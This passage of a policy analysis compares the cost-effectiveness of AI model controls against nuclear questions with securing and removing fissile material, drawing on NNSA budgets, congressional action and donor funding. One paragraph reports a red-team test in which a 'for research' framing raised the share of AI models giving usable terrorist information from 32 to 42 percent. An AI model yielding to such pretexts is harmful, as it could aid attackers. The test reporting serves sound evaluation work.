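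At the middle estimate, a 1.8 percent cut in risk, AI controls are far more cost-effective than upgrades that last one year and clearly less cost-effective than upgrades that last ten. But the ten-year calculation still uses the optimistic assumption that upgrades cut risk by 5 percent. With Bunn's worldwide average instead, upgrades cost $8 million to $16 million per percent per year over ten years, and the AI control needs to cut risk by only 0.6 to 1.3 percent to match them. The one-year calculation overstates the effect of upgrades and understates how long they last, and these two errors roughly cancel out.

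Upgrades also need maintenance to last that long. If upkeep cost $8.6 million a year, the yearly cost would double and the 5.8 percent threshold would fall to 2.9 percent. The Department of Energy plans technical exchanges and exercises to check that foreign partners are maintaining the upgrades it provided. It wants those partners to take over more of the running costs, which would save the United States money but not reduce the total cost.

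Removal lasts longest, and the department describes it as "permanent threat reduction", but the twenty-year estimate depends on what would have happened without the removal. If the owner was about to ship the material out anyway, American funding only made it leave sooner.

AI controls could become more valuable if models become more helpful. In the middle case, an unrestricted model raises the chance of making a device from 0.40 to 0.44. If a later model would raise it to 0.50, the same controls would cut the risk by 4 percent instead of 1.8 percent, provided that open-weight models stayed equally far behind.

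AI controls can also start working sooner. Anthropic and NNSA developed their classifier after a year of testing, while converting a reactor can take almost nine years even when suitable fuel exists. Controls could therefore provide some protection while governments are still securing or removing material.

### Which assumptions change the ranking

The first row of the next table uses the assumptions from the opening example. AI raises the chance of making a device from 0.4 to 0.5, and controls costing $10 million a year prevent half of that increase. Material security costs $86 million for a 5 percent cut that lasts one year. Each later row changes only the assumptions listed in it.

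| Assumptions | AI controls, cost per 1 percent cut | Material security, cost per 1 percent cut |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | $1 million | $17 million |
| AI raises the chance only from 0.400 to 0.404 | $20 million | $17 million |
| Users recover 90 percent of blocked help from open models | $10 million | $17 million |
| Both of the above | $200 million | $17 million |
| Blocked access to sites reduces the 5 percent cut to 1 percent | $1 million | $86 million |
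| Upgrades last ten years | $1 million | $1.7 million |
| Upgrades last ten years and open models replace 90 percent of blocked help | $10 million | $1.7 million |

The starting values favour AI controls because they include a large uplift and no substitutes. If the uplift is weak, material security is slightly ahead. If there are also good substitutes, material security is about twelve times cheaper per unit of risk reduction.

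Some evidence supports assuming weak uplift. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, finds limited evidence that generative AI significantly enhances terrorists' operational capability, though it can make some activities more efficient and accessible. This evidence concerns terrorism in general, and most attacks need little technical knowledge. Building a nuclear device requires much more, so AI could matter more for a nuclear plot than the overall record suggests.

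Closed models can also serve as substitutes, because they differ in which requests they will answer. *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* reports a 2026 test by Tech Against Terrorism, a watchdog supported by the UN's counter-terrorism directorate. Its researchers sent 27 AI models more than 2,300 requests based on real terrorist uses, and 32 percent produced "genuinely usable" information. When the researchers said the information was for research, the share rose to 42 percent.

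If each model had an independent 32 percent chance of giving a useful answer, someone who asked five models would have an 85 percent chance of getting at least one. Real models tend to refuse the same questions, so their chances are not independent. The test also covered terrorism in general, so the success rate for nuclear questions could be much lower. Still, a developer that spends heavily on making its model refuse such questions may achieve little if its competitors' models answer them.

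The largest uncertainty about material security is whether NNSA can enter the most vulnerable sites. If it cannot, the $86 million might buy almost no reduction in risk. AI controls would still make it harder to build a device from material stolen from a site NNSA cannot enter, or from material that left a site years ago. They are therefore most useful as a complement to material security where diplomacy has failed.

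Securing fissile material still protects against groups that get their knowledge from sources AI controls don't cover. An official who doubts that AI developers can withhold the relevant knowledge should therefore prefer securing material, even if its estimated cost per percent of risk reduction is somewhat higher.

Diminishing returns matter even where access is open. Suppose the first $43 million of upgrades cut acquisition by 4 percent, and the second $43 million cut it by 1 percent. The average cost would still be $17 million per percent, but the second $43 million would cost $43 million per percent. A $10 million AI control would need to cut the chance of making a device by about 0.2 percent to be a better use of the last $10 million.

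Removing material from some sites can slow these diminishing returns. Bunn noted that governments can achieve higher security at lower cost when they have fewer facilities to protect. If a country moves its material from five laboratories into one well-guarded store, it can close four sets of guard posts and spend part of the savings on the remaining one. A calculation that treats removal and security upgrades as separate purchases leaves out this benefit.

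### Benefits beyond nuclear terrorism

AI controls may also make it slightly harder for a government to build nuclear weapons, and much of the same system protects against biological and chemical attacks. The budget comparison should list these benefits separately, because nobody has a reliable estimate of their size and including them would overstate how much the controls reduce the risk of nuclear terrorism.

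An official can count either a shared system's full cost and all its benefits, or only the extra cost of the nuclear part and only the nuclear benefits. If a company would spend $8 million of a $10 million system on biological risks anyway, the nuclear part costs $2 million. It needs to cut the chance of making a device by only about 0.12 percent to match material security at $17.2 million per percent. Counting the $2 million cost together with the biological benefits would count the savings from sharing twice.

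Some protection against the theft of nuclear material may cost AI companies nothing extra. Experts consulted by Lackner and Kara noted that models able to write code could help attackers disable intruder detection systems at a nuclear site. AI companies already restrict dangerous help with hacking for other reasons. The Frontier Model Forum points out that the AI capabilities of most concern to nuclear sites also matter for other critical infrastructure.

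This protection reduces nuclear terrorism, so it belongs in the main comparison. Suppose that, in the opening example, unrestricted AI also made thefts by outsiders and insiders 10 percent more likely to succeed, and controls blocked half of that help too. AI controls would then cut the total risk by almost 13 percent instead of 10 percent.

Material security also has shared benefits. Better guards can prevent sabotage that releases radiation, and removing highly enriched uranium (HEU) denies the host government a short route to a weapon. Some of the removed uranium becomes reactor fuel. If an official credits AI controls with making it harder for governments to build weapons, they should credit uranium removal with the same benefit.

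## Do the two compete for the same money, experts and attention?

If an AI company stopped refusing nuclear questions, it would keep the savings, and none of the money would go to NNSA to convert reactors. By the rough estimate given earlier, a large developer spends $4 million to $35 million a year on nuclear controls, excluding the cost to its users.

Government testing of AI models competes with material security for money, because NNSA pays for both from its nonproliferation account. The testers cost perhaps $4 million to $16 million a year. Spending all of that on site security abroad would cut the chance of acquiring material by 0.2 to 0.9 percent, at the previous section's optimistic price of $17.2 million per percent. But developers would lose the cleared experts who can tell them whether a model's answers about weapons are correct.

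Material security competes for money with much larger programmes than AI testing. Congress funds NNSA through a bill that also pays for the Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and harbours. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development*, the president's 2027 budget proposed a 36 percent cut to the Corps. The House Appropriations Committee gave the Corps $3.1 billion more than the president requested and gave NNSA $5.7 billion less. Within NNSA, the request for nuclear weapons is $27.4 billion, more than eleven times the request for nonproliferation. The proposed increase for weapons is about three times the whole nonproliferation account.

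### Which experts do both need?

Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, the two laboratories that design the explosive core of American warheads, employ many of the experts with security clearances who can judge an AI model's answers about weapons. The Department of Energy publishes its planned spending at each laboratory, which gives a rough idea of which programmes rely on these two.

| Work | 2027 request | Share for Los Alamos and Livermore |
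|---|---|---|
| Reactor conversion and material removal | $186.8 million | $0.6 million |
| International Nuclear Security | $61.0 million | $7.6 million |
| Counterterrorism and Counterproliferation, including AI testing | $650.6 million | $242.9 million |

Removing uranium takes fuel engineers, transport specialists and negotiators, and hardly uses the weapons design laboratories. AI testing uses weapons scientists, so it is more likely to delay other weapons work than uranium removal or reactor conversions. The programme that tests AI models also assesses improvised nuclear devices and stolen foreign weapons, and NNSA is modernising seven types of warhead at once.

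NNSA also has trouble keeping the federal staff who manage its programmes. In *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams* (2026), its administrator told a House subcommittee that 16.6 percent of them would be eligible to retire by the end of September 2026. That is roughly 330 people, based on the 1,992 federal staff NNSA expects to have in 2027. Private companies compete for the same skills. A removal needs managers who can obtain permits from the host country, arrange replacement fuel and find an American site to take the material. Extra money doesn't help much if no such managers are available.

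AI companies also draw on nuclear specialists outside government. The Frontier Model Forum relies on outside researchers in nuclear security, nonproliferation and disarmament for its work on nuclear risks. These are small fields, so an expert who advises AI companies has less time to advise governments on research reactors. But the companies can pay for that time, which could help keep people in the field.

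### What do officials and legislators spend their time on?

Williams called modernising the American arsenal NNSA's "foremost priority" and mentioned the agency's assessments of AI only in passing. Williams also argued that nonproliferation doesn't compete with nuclear deterrence, because removing material and preventing terrorism reinforce it. But missions that support the same goal can still compete for managers and money, and the size of the weapons request suggests that the arsenal would take priority over nonproliferation.

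Congress has shown similar priorities. The Congressional Research Service lists the main topics at five hearings on NNSA's 2027 budget in April and May 2026. Members asked about producing plutonium pits, the cores of warheads, at all five. They asked about Iran's nuclear capabilities at three and about cuts to the nonproliferation budget and staff at one. Testing AI models for nuclear risks is not on the list. The Senate Armed Services Committee later asked NNSA for a briefing on how AI could help design and maintain American weapons.

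The list covers only selected topics, so members may have asked about AI testing too. Still, there is little sign that AI controls have crowded out material security in Congress, where both have received much less attention than warheads.

### Where is NNSA's money moving?

NNSA's 2027 request keeps the nonproliferation account almost level but changes how it would spend the money.

| Programme | 2026 | 2027 request | Change |
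|---|---|---|---|
| Material Management and Minimization | $328.0 million | $265.8 million | −19 percent |
| Global Material Security | $525.3 million | $390.6 million | −26 percent |
| Nuclear Counterterrorism and Incident Response | $531.5 million | $685.6 million | +29 percent |
| Whole nonproliferation account | $2,367.0 million | $2,389.6 million | +1 percent |

The cut to Material Management and Minimization comes entirely from plutonium work, which would lose $68.0 million. Funding for reactor conversion and material removal would rise by a combined $5.8 million. The department says it is cutting plutonium work because it is transferring a plutonium-processing operation at Los Alamos to weapons production and because a 2025 presidential order stopped most disposal of surplus plutonium.

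Ending plutonium disposal may create new security costs. The department has identified 19.7 tons of surplus plutonium that American companies could use as reactor fuel, enough for about 2,460 bombs at the IAEA's benchmark of 8 kg per device. Someone will have to guard it wherever it is stored, transported and made into fuel, and part of that cost may fall outside NNSA's nonproliferation account.

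Almost half the cut to Global Material Security falls on preventing dirty bombs and a third on catching smugglers. Security at foreign nuclear sites accounts for the remaining $25 million. NNSA again attributes the cut to the extra money Congress provided for 2026. That would explain a one-year dip, but NNSA plans to spend only $422.8 million on Global Material Security in 2031, a fifth less than in 2026. Nuclear Counterterrorism and Incident Response would grow to $742.1 million by then.

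Most of this growth pays for work other than AI testing, so it is not money moved from guards to AI testing. Of the $154.1 million increase for 2027, $53.4 million is for emergency response teams, $21.5 million for buildings, $20.4 million for nuclear forensics (tracing material to its source) and $6.8 million for emergency management and preparedness. The remaining $52.1 million goes to Nuclear Threat Science, where AI testing is one of many activities. Even if AI testing received half of that, it would account for only 17 percent of the increase.

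NNSA says the emergency teams are busier and must catch up on training they postponed in 2026. They carried out 80 unclassified operations in 2025, and their plans for 2026 included security for all 104 World Cup matches. These teams act mainly at the delivery stage, when a group may already have a working bomb that is hard to detect.

Forensics is meant to deter governments from helping terrorists. In Bunn's example, the chance that a terrorist group acquires a weapon or material is 0.20, and only 0.01 of that comes from a government supplying it. Stopping such supply completely would cut the risk by 5 percent, or less if the group turned to theft. The department also hopes to deter governments from helping unwittingly. If fear of blame led a careless government to guard its material better, forensics would reduce theft too.

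### What has Congress done with the request?

The armed services committees, which authorise spending, both approved the full $2.39 billion requested for nonproliferation in June 2026. The appropriations committees decide how much money NNSA gets. The House appropriations committee voted 34 to 25 for its bill in May, according to ExchangeMonitor's *House Appropriations passes energy and water bill* (2026). The bill would provide $2.08 billion for nonproliferation.

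The House committee wanted foreign countries to depend less on the United States, and said it was refocusing Global Material Security on the work that matters most to national security. Democrats on the House Appropriations Committee replied that the 12 percent cut from the 2026 level would leave Americans "more vulnerable to nuclear threats". The effect depends on whether the cut falls on countries that can pay for their own security.

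The bill then moved slowly. *House sets action on Energy-Water, other spending bills* (Picon, 2026) reported that members had prepared amendments on data centres and energy prices for the June floor debate. In late July, appropriators were still stuck on full-year bills, according to *Energy, enviro spending work teeters in the Senate* (Picon, 2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the text of its own version on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year, so the two chambers still had to agree on a final amount.

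The House figure is a poor guide to that amount. The House bill for 2026 would have cut nonproliferation funding by 17 percent, and House Appropriations Committee Democrats made the same objection. Energy Communities Alliance's *House Energy and Water Releases Report on Appropriations Bill* put the proposed amount at $1.98 billion, $412 million less than in 2025. Congress eventually provided $2.37 billion, restoring 93 percent of the proposed cut.

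### Do private donors have to choose?

A foundation can move a grant from nuclear security to AI much more easily than Congress can move money between programmes. The MacArthur Foundation, long one of the largest private funders of nuclear policy work, announced in 2021 that it would leave the field. Its programme had focused on reducing stocks of fissile material, and the foundation left after concluding that it was unlikely to reach its goals. Its departure made nuclear researchers more dependent on the remaining donors, though MacArthur did not leave to fund AI controls.

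Private giving for all nuclear security work has since amounted to a few tens of millions of dollars a year. Donors interested in AI have more to spend. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million for technical AI safety research in a single call for proposals. The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund started in 2023 with more than $10 million from companies and foundations. Most of this money goes to problems other than nuclear misuse, so the totals reflect donors' greater interest in AI generally and are a poor measure of spending on nuclear refusals.

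Grants are too small to pay for guards around the world, but they can pay for research and unofficial talks that make government spending possible. Suppose a $1 million grant raises the chance that an owner accepts a $20 million uranium removal by ten percentage points. The grant is worthwhile if the removal is worth more than $30 million, because the net gain is then more than $10 million, and a tenth of that covers the grant. A donor choosing between such a grant and AI research should compare what an additional grant would achieve in each field. The loss of a major funder may have left good nuclear projects without money.

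### Should AI developers pay for material security?

The proposal that AI developers pay directly for guards or uranium removal has no named advocate. The Frontier Model Forum comes closest. It thinks facility security may deserve more effort than testing models for nuclear knowledge, but it has not offered to pay for that security. If its members share that view, contributing money would be a natural next step.

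Private money has helped secure fissile material before. In 2002 Russia took back about 48 kg of HEU from the Vinca research institute in Serbia. The institute also wanted help with its used fuel. The US government could not legally fund that help, whatever its budget, so the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, settled the dispute by promising $5 million.

An AI company could pay for similar things today, but almost all of them would need someone's consent.

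| Possible contribution | Who would have to agree |
|---|---|
| Replacement fuel or compensation for a reactor owner | The owner, the host government and its nuclear regulator |
| Transport casks or mobile processing equipment | NNSA, and the host government before each use |
| Guards, sensors and accounting at a foreign site | The operator and the host government |
| Training site staff to recognise AI-assisted deception | The site operator |
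| Cleared experts to test AI models | NNSA, and Congress if companies had to pay a fee |

Training would be the easiest to arrange because it does not require moving material or revealing a site's weaknesses. It also addresses a danger that the companies' own products contribute to. Sensors and guards are harder, because few governments would show a foreign technology company where their defences are weak. The company could give money to NNSA, which already accepts contributions from friendly governments for projects abroad. NNSA would need legal authority to accept a company's donation, and it spends more than 95 percent of its Global Material Security budget through American laboratories and businesses. Where those laboratories are short of staff, a donation would not buy much extra work.

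Experts who test AI models have a conflict of interest if the company that makes the models pays them and can withdraw the money after a bad result. A compulsory fee would reduce that danger. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates. A fee covering the testers would total $4 million to $16 million a year, which is small for the leading developers. NNSA could spend the savings on foreign sites if Congress agreed.

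A charge could also reflect the extra risk that AI creates, but nobody could calculate that risk reliably. Suppose an attack has a 1 percent chance per decade and would cost $4 trillion. In the earlier middle case, AI would still add 8 percent to the risk after refusals, an expected loss of $320 million a year. In the low case it would add about 1 percent, or $38 million. Three-quarters of the added risk in the middle case comes from help that users get elsewhere after a refusal, mostly from open-weight models, and a government might be unable to charge foreign developers that release their models for free.

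Private contributions might also replace public money instead of adding to it. If companies gave $25 million for security at foreign sites and Congress then cut the programme by the same amount, the sites would be no safer. The House committee already wants other countries to pay more, so it might treat company donations as a reason to spend less. Contributions for work that the government cannot fund, as at Vinca, avoid this problem. Companies might also expect lighter regulation in return, which would not be worth granting if it weakened controls on biological or cyber misuse.

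### Could AI controls give false reassurance?

Another position is that developers should keep AI controls because they are cheap for governments. It also has no named advocate in exactly that form. Anthropic and NNSA's arrangement is consistent with it, since the company runs the classifier and the government supplies only expertise. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* also supports keeping controls, but on the grounds that existing dangers do not excuse careless developers. The cost argument is sound, but it covers only the government's share. If governments pay only for a few testers, even a small benefit may justify that spending, though the company and its users still bear the rest of the cost.

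The main objection is that officials may think a safer chatbot has solved a problem that depends mostly on uranium. Among critics, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute has done the work that best supports this concern. If a model never learned secret weapons data, its failure to reveal any is little evidence of how good the controls are. Announcing a successful test could then make the public feel safer without lowering the risk.

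This reassurance could cancel the benefit of refusals by shifting a small amount of money. In the middle case, refusals reduce the risk by 1.8 percent. Well-chosen security upgrades cost $17.2 million for each percent of risk reduction, so Congress would undo that benefit by cutting about $31 million from them. In the low case, a cut of less than $1 million would be enough.

There is no public evidence so far that AI controls have taken money from fissile material security. Neither NNSA nor the House committee has cited AI controls in explaining its proposed cuts to guarding or removing fissile material.
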